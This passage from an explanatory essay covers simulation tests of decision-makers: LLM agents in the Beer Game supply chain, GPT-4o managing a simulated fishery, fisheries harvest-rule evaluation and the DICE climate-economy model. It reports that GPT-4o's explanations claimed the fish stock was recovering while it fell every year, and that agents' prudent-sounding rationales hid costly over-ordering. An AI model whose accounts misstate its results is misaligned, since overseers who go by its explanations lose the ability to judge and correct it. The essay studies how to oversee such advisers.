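| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's average was 33 percent below the students' and Qwen's 77 percent below, which puts the average student team at somewhere around 5,900 to 6,900. So a company that hired GPT-5 mini on the strength of its average could still have drawn a game that cost well over what a typical student team spent. (The worst student team may of course have done worse still.)

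### Why the same agents play such different games

Long and colleagues call this problem agent bullwhip. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week within a game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its order in a given week varies between repeated games with the same demand. If *q*(*k*, *t*) is the order that company *k* places in week *t*, the quantity to watch is

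*σ*²(*k*, *t*) = variance of *q*(*k*, *t*) across repeated games

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one company to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same company. Qwen's agents showed both patterns. In week 15, orders varied little between games for the retailer but a great deal for the distributor and factory.

Language models' output is partly random, so one retailer may order two cases more than another in the same situation. Its wholesaler then has two fewer cases and changes its own order, and because deliveries take time, the difference affects later weeks too. The agents' orders diverged even when Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at four cases every week.

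A common way to reduce randomness in a model's answers is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 samples for every order, and the games still varied widely. They attribute this to the model's underlying way of ordering, which overreacts to backlogs and neglects the supply line, so a vote among its answers tends to select the same poor reasoning.

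That explains why the games go badly, but not fully why they differ, since a model that always made the same mistake would play the same game every time. Close votes can explain the rest. Suppose a model facing a backlog orders 8 cases in 55 percent of samples and 20 cases in the other 45 percent. A vote among 100 samples will still choose 20 about 13 percent of the time, and the four agents make 100 decisions in a 25-week game. The supply chain then amplifies any resulting differences in orders. Long and colleagues similarly note that voting would have to remove nearly all of the randomness to stop it from spreading.

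### What spending limits and further training changed

A simple spending limit worked better than voting. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which blocked the huge orders that agents placed when they ran short. With Qwen, the average cost fell by 22 percent and the cost of the worst game by 45 percent, and the standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 percent of the average. An overseer can easily understand and enforce the limit without knowing how much the agent should order. But a real company would have to set the limit without knowing its total demand in advance, and a limit that is too tight would stop it from responding to a genuine surge.

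Further training reduced costs more. The researchers had Qwen play many simulated games with random demand and trained it to favor decisions that led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in other games. They then tested it on the classic pattern, in which demand steps up from four to eight. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst game cost 1,353, less than the average game before training.

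Training worked when a single model learned from the experience of all four companies. When each company trained its own model on its own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. Real supply chains consist mostly of separate firms that don't share their financial records, so each firm would find it easiest to train its agent on its own costs, as in the case that failed.

### Typhoon warnings that raised costs

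*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests newer models on a different version of the game, in which an importer replaces the distributor and receives goods from an overseas factory through a port. On day 11, a warning gives a 50 percent chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer must order by day 12 to receive goods before a closure.

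A sensible response to the typhoon risk is small. A closure would cut off three days of the importer's supply at four units a day, or 12 units, so a 50 percent chance of closure gives an expected shortage of six units. Joo and colleagues simulated a simple rule of ordering enough to bring the stock plus the supply line back to a fixed target. Raising the importer's target by half the expected shortage worked best, but it lowered the chain's expected cost by only about 1 percent. Larger buffers did worse, partly because extra stock costs money every day whether or not the typhoon comes.

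The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains that AI agents ran:

| Agents' model | Cost above the simple rule's, in normal weather | Average cost added by the warnings | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% | 17.0 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% | 26.3 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 61.9 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% | 169.4 | 27% at most |

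For comparison, the simple rule's chain cost about 593 in normal weather. Opus and Sonnet had higher costs with the warnings than without them in all ten demand patterns tested. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting with one wording of the instructions, so other settings or wordings might give better results.

Terra's agents ordered about as much extra stock as a rule that covers the full expected shortage would set, and the other three chains ordered roughly two to four times as much. Much of it went to the wrong places, because retailers and wholesalers stocked up although the port does not supply them directly. Their orders can drain the importer's stock just before its supply stops. This happened in Sonnet's chain, where most of the loss in a correctly predicted closure came from a shortage at the importer. False alarms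 caused 44 to 90 percent of the losses, but on average no chain gained from the warnings even when the port did close.

An overseer who read the agents' explanations might have noticed nothing wrong. One Sonnet retailer said it was ordering a little more than customers usually buy, to keep some stock in reserve, because of the possible closure, which sounds prudent on its own. The problem appears when someone adds up the orders of all four companies and compares the total with the same chain's total without a warning. Joo and colleagues could make that comparison because they could run the same demand with and without the warning.

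### Measuring an adviser one could not outthink

With a simulator, an overseer can judge ordering advice without being good at ordering. Someone who would have ordered 48 cases instead of 12 can still compare total costs to see which adviser did better. The simulator also shows in a short run results that would otherwise take months, and it can replay the same months without the advice.

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small AI models in a related four-company game for less than a dollar in fees, but its results show that a single set of games can mislead. Amar reran games with GPT-6 Luna using the same demand and the same fire at the supplier's plant. In one case, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in another. The fire made the factory's swings about six times as large in one set of games and made almost no difference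 in the other.

In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed to return a usable answer, and the program recorded each failure as an order of zero. These false orders inflated both the swings and the count of rule violations. Amar now records failures separately and recommends that others do the same.

An overseer therefore needs to test an adviser over many games and look at the bad ones. Suppose an adviser makes a ruinous series of orders in one game out of 50. A test of 30 games has about a 55 percent chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 150 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, it would barely change the average cost. A company that would go bankrupt if a season cost 8,000 should prefer an adviser whose seasons reliably cost 4,500 to one whose seasons average 3,900 but occasionally cost 8,600.

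The same standard should apply to people. Sterman found that replacing his players with the rules he had fitted to their own decisions lowered costs by about 5 percent, because the rules were consistent. An unreliable AI agent may still perform better than the manager it replaces, and an overseer can only find out by testing both on the same games.

### From the game to a real supply chain

Sterman compared US production of consumer goods, intermediate goods and raw materials from 1947 to 1987, and found that swings were larger and came later further from the customer, as they do in the game. But the pattern may have a different cause in the economy, because real companies order in batches, change their prices and compete for scarce goods, all of which Croson and Donohue excluded. Sterman doubts that individual managers forget what they have on order. He suspects that the problem arises in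 markets such as commercial construction, where each firm knows its own projects but not how much its competitors have under way.

The game is also much simpler than a real supply chain. It has one product, a factory with unlimited capacity, and customers who wait for late beer, though real customers might buy elsewhere. Its costs are fixed and known, whereas a real company may not know how much money it loses when it disappoints a customer. Joo and colleagues warn that their setting may be far from real supply chains for similar reasons.

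These gaps make a bad result more informative than a good one. An agent that cannot steadily manage a single product with constant demand gives a company little reason to trust it with thousands of products and unpredictable customers. A good result shows that the agent can handle delays under the game's rules, but further training in the same game may have fitted it closely to those rules. A company could narrow the gap by building a simulator based on its own products, delays and past demand. Somebody would then have to judge whether the simulator resembles the company. Fisheries scientists face a similar problem when they test harvest rules without knowing the true state of the sea.

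## Testing harvest rules in simulated fisheries

A fishing company manages a stock it can't count, and the stock's inflow depends on how many fish the company leaves in the sea. Suppose a stock of *S* tonnes grows each year by

growth = 0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/2000)

A small stock produces few young and a large one runs short of food, so growth is zero at both 0 and 2,000 tonnes. Growth peaks at 200 tonnes a year when the stock is 1,000 tonnes. A fleet that takes 250 tonnes a year therefore takes more than this stock can replace at any size.

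| Year | Stock at start | Growth | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 950 | 200 | 250 |
| 3 | 900 | 198 | 250 |
| 6 | 734 | 186 | 250 |
| 9 | 516 | 153 | 250 |
| 11 | 302 | 103 | 250 |
| 12 | 154 | 57 | 211 at most |

An official who watched only the catch would see nothing wrong for eleven years. If the catch were cut to 200 tonnes a year in year 3, the fish would still run out within fifty years, because a stock of 900 tonnes grows by only 198 tonnes a year. A rule that takes a fifth of the current stock each year works better. At 900 tonnes it takes 180, so the stock starts to recover. But the rule requires an estimate of the stock, and somebody has to find out what happens when the estimate is wrong.

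### Sole owners who bought too many boats

The usual explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons, in which fish that one owner leaves in the sea may be caught by another. Erling Moxnes of the University of Bergen ruled out this cause in a 1998 experiment, *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, by giving each participant sole rights to an identical simulated stock that had never been fished. The 83 participants, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, decided how many boats to order and what share of the fleet to keep in port. On average, they built up 60 percent more fishing capacity than was optimal and drove the stock 15 percent below its optimal level.

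Moxnes (2012) points out in *The Tragedy of Overshoots* that the participants included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers. He compares their problem to filling a glass through a funnel. Anyone who closes the tap only when the glass is full will spill, because the funnel still holds water. A fleet is like the funnel, since boats go on catching fish for many years after the owner stops buying more. The participants' decisions were consistent with a simple rule of buying another boat whenever profits grew. When they should have stopped, profits were large and still rising, while the information about fish growth was uncertain. They neglected the future catch of boats they already owned, much as players in the Beer Game neglected beer they had already ordered.

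### GPT-4o as fleet manager

Paranoan, Putranti and colleagues, including Moxnes, rebuilt the simulation and had GPT-4o make the decisions for twenty simulated years (*Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making*, 2025). The score, called fortune, is the owner's equity (the fleet's value minus debt) plus 1.09 for every tonne of fish left in the sea.

| | Boats at the end | Equity | Fish left (tonnes) | Score |
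|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | 5 | 13,574 | 5,774 | about 19,900 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 11,087 | 10,432 | about 22,500 |

GPT-4o made less money than the human but won because it left more fish. The human would have won if a tonne of remaining fish had counted for less than about 0.53. GPT-4o's instructions stated that remaining fish would count.

Paranoan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's strategy as cautious and adaptive. The transcript in *Supplementary Materials for Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making* (2025) supports "cautious" better than "adaptive". GPT-4o bought one boat in the first year and never bought another. From the fourth year on, it made the same decision every time, keeping 10 percent of the fleet in port. In its explanations, it repeatedly gave the recovery of the fish as a goal and once mentioned a "slight increase in biomass stabilization", but the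 stock fell in all twenty years, though more and more slowly. An overseer who read only the explanations would have misjudged what was happening to the stock.

The test was also easier than the original because the rebuilt model sets every random error to zero, so GPT-4o saw the exact size of the stock each year. Moxnes thinks uncertain information about the fish was part of what misled his players. The human series contains only whole numbers of boats, so it looks like one person's game rather than an average of 83. Paranoan and colleagues caution that they ran one model once, and that GPT-4o may have recalled good fishing policies from its training data. They suggest changing the simulation's parameters to test whether it did. Comparing the results with the best possible policy would help too, because a manager can also lose money by fishing too little.

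OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer fishery tests often use GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. These tests examine whether agents will hold back for one another's sake, which is the problem Moxnes excluded. The agents also don't order boats, so the tests can't show whether they would order too many. In the version that *Social Priors* (2026) describes, five AI agents share 100 tons of fish for twelve months, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), all five agents asked for that amount in the first month without anyone proposing it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the simulation with teams built on GPT-4.1 and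 three other models.

### Good advice next to bad advice

In *Are advice adhered to*, Moxnes (2009) also tested what people do when somebody tells them the right answer. Each participant in the experiment owned a reindeer herd and the lichen pasture that fed it in winter. The previous owner had let the herd grow to 1,850 animals, and the lichen had thinned from 50 to 24.4 millimetres. The goal was to reach the largest sustainable herd as quickly as possible.

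Every participant got advice from two advisers. One, whom Moxnes calls the populist, recommended keeping the herd at 1,800 and watching what happened. The other recommended the optimal policy, which was selling every animal for a year and then building the herd up again. Some participants got the second recommendation from an "activist", who blamed the previous owner's greed and gave no argument about the pasture itself. The rest got it from a "systems analyst", who explained that the lichen had shrunk because the reindeer ate more than grew back.

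The participants had enough information to see that the populist was wrong. A thousand reindeer eat 4 millimetres of lichen a year, so 1,850 eat 7.4. The lichen had lost 2.5 millimetres in the last year, so it must have grown by about 4.9. A herd of 1,800 would eat 7.2 millimetres, so the lichen would keep shrinking.

| Advice | People | Average herd in first year | Lichen in year 10 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
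| None | 33 | 1,701 | 12 |
| Populist and systems analyst | 70 | 1,450 | 19 |
| Populist and activist | 64 | 1,240 | 25 |
| Optimal policy | | 0 | 30 |

Good advice helped even when people also received bad advice, though Moxnes estimates that 56 percent of people were unaffected, and only 8 percent followed the optimal advice exactly. The comparison with the group that got no advice is less secure than the one between the two advisers, because that group had taken part in earlier years. People did better with the activist, who gave no reasons they could check, than with the analyst, who gave reasons they could check. Students who had just had 9 to 15 hours of teaching on stocks and flows responded more to the analyst than military personnel without such teaching did, but even these students did no better with the analyst than with the activist.

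This weakens the case for checking advice by inspecting the adviser's reasoning. The people in this experiment responded to forceful wording, which happened to accompany the right policy. If a developer trained an AI adviser on such people's approval, it would probably learn to assert and accuse rather than explain, whatever it was recommending. In a later experiment, *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) found that expert advice countered people's tendency to wait and see, but that most of the benefit disappeared when competing, misleading advice supported waiting.

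### How management strategy evaluation works

Fisheries scientists use a method called management strategy evaluation, which relies less on the overseer's intuition. They test a whole way of running a fishery, from the surveys to the quota, in simulation before anyone tries it at sea.

1. Managers, scientists and fishing groups agree on what they want in measurable terms, such as a high long-term catch, small changes from year to year, and a low chance of the stock falling below a danger level.
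2. Scientists build several rival models of the fishery. In one the growth factor might be 0.4, as in the example above, and in another 0.2.
3. The computer simulates a survey of the fish, with errors. The decision rule gets only the survey result, never the true stock.
4. The rule turns that result into a quota. The simulated fleet fishes, perhaps exceeding the quota, and the true stock changes.
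5. The computer repeats this year after year for decades, many times over, for every combination of rule and model. People then compare the results.

Under the rule that sets the catch at a fifth of the estimated stock, surveys that always read 30 percent too high lead the fleet to take 26 percent of the true stock. The stock then settles at 700 tonnes instead of 1,000, and the yearly catch falls modestly, from 200 tonnes to 182. But if the surveys show twice the true stock, the fleet takes 40 percent and the fish dwindle to nothing. The simulation shows these outcomes, so nobody has to foresee them.

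The comparison in step 5 rarely produces a single winner. A sample chart by Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) scores three rules on measures including short-term catch, long-term catch, stability of landings and the chance of staying above the danger level. Choosing between more fish and steadier landings is a political decision, and an official who cannot mentally simulate a fish stock can still make it. But the official depends on whoever built the models. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that the method's success depends on how well it represents uncertainty.

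The commission that manages skipjack tuna in the Indian Ocean adopted a harvest rule in 2016 (Joint tuna RFMO, 2018). The rule set a limit of about 470,000 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020. Fleets caught about 600,000 tonnes in 2018, partly because the member countries had not agreed how to divide the limit. The stock stayed above its target, so the excess did no obvious damage, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the fleets had not followed it. Simulations that test a harvest rule should therefore include fleets that catch more than the rule allows.

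### Harvest rules that an AI system learned

Management strategy evaluation can only compare rules that somebody has thought of. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that score well. They studied walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under special licences in about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada.

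Walleye numbers are hard to manage because a few years produce far more young than the rest. In the simulator, each year has a 2.5 percent chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The simulated managers see the total weight of fish in a survey, with a typical error of 10 percent. Some also see the average weight of a fish.

The researchers set three goals: the largest total catch, a catch that is steady from year to year, and the largest catch of trophy fish, meaning fish more than ten years old. They compared the learned rules with simple ones. The simplest takes the same share of the stock every year. Canada's recommended precautionary rule allows no fishing below a lower stock level, then raises the share in a straight line as the stock grows to an upper level. They tested that rule with its standard settings and with settings that a computer search had tuned to each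 goal. Each score in the table is the average of 500 simulations, each covering 1,000 years, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

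For the first two goals, the learned rules did no better than a well-tuned simple rule. This surprised the researchers, who had expected knowing the average weight of the fish to help with every goal. The simple rule is easier for an overseer to check because it has three numbers that anyone can read, while the learned rules have a few thousand parameters that nobody can inspect. When both perform equally well, an overseer has no reason to accept a learned rule.

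For trophy fish, the learned rule that used both measurements scored about 30 percent higher than the best alternative. After a huge year class, it delayed harvesting those fish until they were roughly 8 to 15 years old, then took a large share of them in a short burst. When there are already many fish, the rule tends to reduce fishing as their total weight increases, which looks wrong on paper and might be enough for an official to reject it. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues could explain the rule's behaviour only by following it through simulated years and seeing which fish it left to grow older.

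The trophy column also shows that an "optimized" rule may not be the best version of that rule. Taking a constant share is practically a special case of the precautionary rule, with both stock levels set near zero, so the tuned precautionary rule should score at least as well. It scored 89, while the constant share scored 96. The search tried 70 settings and seems to have missed better ones. Readers can see such a failure only if the table also includes a simple rule for comparison.

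The researchers trained and tested their rules in the same simulator, so the 30 percent gain holds only if Alberta's lakes resemble it. The field has grown since then, but whether they do remains unsettled. The July 2025 revision cites new work by Ju and colleagues on learning fishing policies offline (from a fixed set of existing data) and a review by Kühn and colleagues of machine learning in fisheries. The revision leaves open how to extend learned rules to fish spread unevenly over an area, and whether such rules can accommodate Indigenous practices such as rotating harvests between places.

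### Choosing a rule without knowing which model is right

A rule tuned to one model may do badly if another is true. Analysts who use robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, look for policies that do acceptably across many plausible models instead of best in one. They take a candidate policy, search for the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them, and repeat.

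Suppose scientists can't tell whether the growth factor in the example is 0.4 or 0.2. The table shows the long-run yearly catch, in tonnes, under three rules.

| Share taken each year | Growth factor 0.4 | Growth factor 0.2 | Largest shortfall from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 15% | 188 | 75 | 25 |
| 10% | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The 15 percent rule is never the best of the three, but its results are always close to the best. It is a better choice than the 20 percent rule unless the official is more than 86 percent sure of the higher growth factor. If the higher factor is correct, choosing the 15 percent rule over the 20 percent rule reduces the catch by 12 tonnes a year.

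The choice of rule depends heavily on which models are in the table. If somebody added a third model with a growth factor of 0.1, all three rules would eventually empty the sea in that model, and only a much smaller catch would look robust. A fishing lobby could leave out the pessimistic model, and a campaign group could add an extreme one. An AI adviser that picks both the models and the policy can likewise determine the answer through its choice of models. An overseer should ask why each model is there and have somebody other than the adviser propose a few more.

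### When every model leaves out the same thing

Models that disagree about growth may still leave out the same thing, so a rule can pass tests in all of them and fail in a real fishery. According to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, nearly all the theory behind harvest rules assumed that the number of young fish varies in a regular way, without the rare, huge year classes that walleye and several other species have. Analysts usually attributed these year classes to the environment and left them out. When the simulator included them, the best simple rules did worse than the learned ones only when the goal was trophy fish. An omission can therefore matter for some goals and not others, and nobody could have known which before adding the missing feature to the simulator.

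Defenders of the method reply that a harvest rule doesn't have to be right for decades, because people keep measuring the fish. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2019) counts this feedback loop among the features that make such strategies effective. Managers can also use the models to decide in advance what would count as a surprise. Suppose they adopt the 15 percent rule with a stock of 1,000 tonnes, but warming water, which neither model includes, has cut the growth factor to 0.12. After five years the more pessimistic model predicts 810 tonnes, but the true stock is 657. One survey with a 10 percent error might not be enough to show that neither model fits, but several low ones in a row would be. Under a revision rule agreed at the start, managers could then cut the catch to 5 percent, which the stock can sustain even at 0.12, while scientists rebuild the models.

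Agreeing on the trigger at the start matters because people are bad at revising a plan once they have committed to it. In the reindeer experiment, many participants saw the lichen thin every year, which was evidence that their plan was failing, and Moxnes found that advice had at best a weak effect on how they responded. A trigger set in advance leaves less room for argument, though fleets can still ignore the resulting limit, as the skipjack case shows.

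The reply is strongest when the system changes fast enough for people to measure the change but slowly enough for them to rescue it. Groundwater may change too slowly. The aquifer holds 4,000 million cubic metres, and farmers who evaded the fifty-year pumping cap completely would remove only 50 million more a year than farmers who obeyed it. If the authority measured its water as roughly as the simulated managers measure walleye, that difference would take eight years to grow as large as a typical error in a single measurement. More precise measurements from wells and meters would shorten the wait. So would measuring how much the farms pump, because that changes as soon as farmers start to cheat.

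## The DICE climate-economy model and its disputed assumptions

Nobody has yet observed what 3 °C of warming does to the world economy, but a government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions has to weigh that cost against harm a century away. To do so, the United States and other governments have used integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together.

These models come in two kinds. Cost-benefit models are small, put a money value on climate damage, and find the policy with the greatest net benefit. Process-based models describe power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in detail, and modellers usually use them to find a cheap way to meet a target that others have chosen, such as 2 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies mostly on process-based models for its work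 on cutting emissions, although many of them overestimated the future cost of solar power.

The best-known cost-benefit model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. The Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing it in 1989 and shared the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this work. Other researchers still adapt it. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), for example, used a modified version to estimate the cost of the warming that aircraft cause.

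### From output to welfare

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the equations of DICE-2023. A working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives most of the constants. The model treats the world as one economy with one product and moves forward five years at a time.

1. Output: capital *K*, labour *L* and productivity *A* produce *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7.
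2. Emissions: in 2020, every 1,000 dollars of output released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without any climate policy, this figure would fall by 1.5 percent a year at first. Policy prevents a share *μ* of the emissions.
3. Carbon: emissions add to the stock in the atmosphere, and land and oceans absorb a smaller share of them as total emissions grow.
4. Temperature: each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Some of that warming arrives within years and the rest over centuries.
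5. Damage: warming destroys a share *Ω* of output.
6. Abatement: preventing emissions uses up a further share, which for 2020 is 0.109 × *μ*^2.6. Eliminating all emissions that year would have cost 11 percent of output, but halving them only 1.8 percent.
7. Welfare: people consume or invest what is left, and the model adds up the welfare that their consumption brings.

The damage in step 5 comes from a damage function, an equation that turns warming into economic loss:

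*Ω* = *ψ*₁ × *T* + *ψ*₂ × *T*²

*T* is the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. The constant *ψ*₁ is zero and *ψ*₂ is 0.003467, so the loss is 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C and 12.5 percent at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus reached the 3.1 percent by adding 1.6 points from a survey of published estimates, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and half a point, on their own judgment, for effects that nobody has reliably measured.

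Total welfare *W* is

*W* = sum over all periods of *L* × *c*^(1−*η*)/(1−*η*) × *D*

where *L* is now the population, *c* is consumption per person and *D* is a discount factor that shrinks with time. The constant *η* sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. At the working paper's value of 1.5, a dollar adds only about a third as much welfare for someone twice as rich.

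The computer searches for the path of saving and emissions cuts that maximizes *W*. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* notes that this search assumes perfect foresight, since the calculation includes every future cost and damage from the start. Under current policies, DICE-2023 projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. On the path that maximizes *W*, it projects 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 and a carbon price of 115 dollars a tonne by 2050.

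### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

The benefits of cutting emissions mostly come much later than the costs, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate *R*, the yearly rate at which a future gain or loss shrinks in today's terms. The standard formula is

*R* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is the rate of time preference, which is how much less people's welfare counts for each year further into the future. The variable *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* is the constant from the welfare equation. The formula discounts future benefits both because they come later and because the people who receive them will probably be richer.

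The present value of a loss *n* years from now is the loss divided by (1 + *R*)^*n*, where *R* is the annual discount rate. A loss of 1 trillion dollars in 100 years is worth about 249 billion dollars today at 1.4 percent, 52 billion at 3 percent and 7.6 billion at 5 percent. An official using the 1.4 percent rate would spend 33 times as much to prevent that loss as an official using the 5 percent rate.

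Economists usually report the result as the social cost of carbon, the value today of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with five fixed discount rates:

| Discount rate | Value today of losing $1 trillion in 100 years | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $485 |
| 2% | $138 billion | $176 |
| 3% | $52 billion | $87 |
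| 4% | $20 billion | $49 |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $32 |

Their standard settings give 50 dollars on the best path, with a rate that starts at 4.5 percent and declines.

The British economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the UK government, set *δ* close to zero because he thinks a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born. He set *η* at 1, which gives a discount rate of roughly 1.4 percent. Nordhaus chose values that match market returns, and in his 2008 work these gave about 5.5 percent. The case for market rates is that money has other uses. If investments earn 5 percent, 7.6 billion dollars invested today would grow to a trillion in a century, so spending 50 billion today to prevent a trillion-dollar loss a century from now would leave descendants poorer than investing it. This argument holds only if somebody makes the investment, nobody spends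 it in the meantime, and it reaches the people whom the warming harms.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, reports that Stern's assumptions implied a social cost of carbon above 200 dollars, while Nordhaus's implied about 20 dollars or less. If the two had swapped assumptions, each would have reached roughly the other's result. Pindyck argues that economics can't settle who is right and that the rate of time preference, *δ*, is a choice for policymakers.

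### Thirty years of revisions

The advice has also changed as Nordhaus has revised the model. Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reran the 1992 version, which put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2015 at about 4.50 dollars. The 2016 version put it at 31 dollars, an increase that Nordhaus calls unsettling.

The cost rose nearly sevenfold because the effects of several revisions multiplied. The new treatment of carbon raised it by 66 percent, the new damage function by 59 percent, the new welfare settings by 47 percent and a higher estimate of present output by 36 percent. Several smaller changes followed, one of which lowered the cost. A reviewer who judged each revision tolerable on its own might not have expected so large a combined increase.

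In 1992, DICE projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air for 2015, close to the actual figure of 400. But the same version projected industrial emissions about 18 percent too high for that year, so errors may have partly cancelled out. The economic projections needed much larger corrections. Nordhaus raised his estimate of world output in 2100 by a factor of about three and a half, and nobody can check the new estimate until then.

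Other researchers have kept most of the model and changed a few inputs. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (Glanemann, Willner and Levermann, 2020) gave the 2013 version a damage function based on how countries' economic growth has varied with temperature. *Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang, 2021) changed the cost of abatement so that early emissions cuts make later ones cheaper.

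| Version | Warming on the best path |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016, standard settings | 3 °C or more |
| DICE-2023, standard settings | 2.6 °C |
| Glanemann and colleagues, new damages | 2.0 °C |
| Grubb and colleagues, new abatement costs | below 2.3 °C |
| Grubb and colleagues, new abatement costs and triple damages | below 2.0 °C |

Glanemann and colleagues also found that the best level of warming stayed around 2 °C or lower for nearly all the values of *δ* and *η* they tried. This qualifies the dispute over discounting, but the result depends on damages being large. Holding warming near today's level is extremely expensive, so once damages are large enough, increasing them further barely changes the best target. When the researchers varied the damage estimate within its statistical uncertainty, the likely range for the best target was 1.8 to 3 °C. They also caution that the past link between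 temperature and growth may not hold in a much hotter world.

### Pindyck's case against the numbers

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck calls these models close to useless for policy analysis. He objects most strongly to the damage function. He argues that no economic theory determines its shape and that the data can't establish its constants, because studies of weather and the economy cover short periods and small temperature changes. He adds that Nordhaus supported his damage figures by citing an IPCC range, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of similar models.

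The shape of the damage curve matters even if everyone agrees on the damage from moderate warming. Suppose one curve rises with the square of temperature and another with the cube, and both give a loss of 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C. At 2 °C they differ by only about half a percentage point, but at 6 °C the square gives a loss of about 12 percent and the cube about 25 percent.

Modellers often respond to doubts of this kind by giving each constant a range of possible values and running the model thousands of times. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argues that this achieves nothing when nobody knows the right equation or the right ranges. The output would look more scientific but add no knowledge about the damage.

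For the same reason, agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) used a separately built model and estimated 185 dollars a tonne with a 2 percent discount rate, close to DICE-2023's 176. Barrage and Nordhaus regard this closeness as support for their estimate. It makes a programming error less likely, but models that draw on overlapping damage research could all be wrong if that research contained a mistake like the one behind a climate damage estimate that a journal later retracted.

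Nordhaus accepts much of this criticism. He writes that there are "no useful historical observations" for damages because the future climate will be so unlike the past. He and Barrage also warn against using their damage function above 4 °C. The two sides disagree more about whether to publish an estimate anyway than about what economists know.

### The small chance of a very large loss

Stern's objection is that the usual damage functions leave out some of the worst things that could happen. One reason to take very high warming seriously is a formula that Pindyck borrows from climate science:

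total warming = direct warming / (1 − *f*)

Doubling carbon dioxide directly causes about 1.2 °C of warming. Feedback loops add to this. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the strength of these loops, *f*, is 0.6, the total warming is 3 °C. At 0.7 it is 4 °C, and at 0.8 it is 6 °C, so a small error in *f* matters more the higher *f* is. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range for the total to 2.5–4 °C, which weakens Pindyck's claim that the figure may be unknowable, but higher values remain possible.

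A rare disaster can dominate the calculation. If warming has a 95 percent chance of costing 3 percent of consumption and a 5 percent chance of costing half of it, the average loss is 5.35 percent. People who dislike risk would pay more than that to avoid the gamble. If *η* measures that dislike and is set at 1.5, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 6.7 percent, although DICE does not use *η* this way. A model that included only the likely outcome would put the loss at 3 percent, less than half as much.

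Simon Dietz and Stern added such risks to DICE in 2015, along with steeper damages and effects on economic growth. Grubb and colleagues note that with these changes, the model can produce optimal paths in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to keep warming well below 2 °C.

Nobody has observed the steeper curve either. Pindyck agrees with Stern that catastrophe matters most, but he doubts that any integrated assessment model can estimate its likelihood or size. However, leaving catastrophe out of a model amounts to a very optimistic assumption about its size. The extra 1 percent for tipping points in DICE-2023 is an attempt to include catastrophe, but nobody can yet tell whether it is too little.

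### Abatement costs that ignore the past

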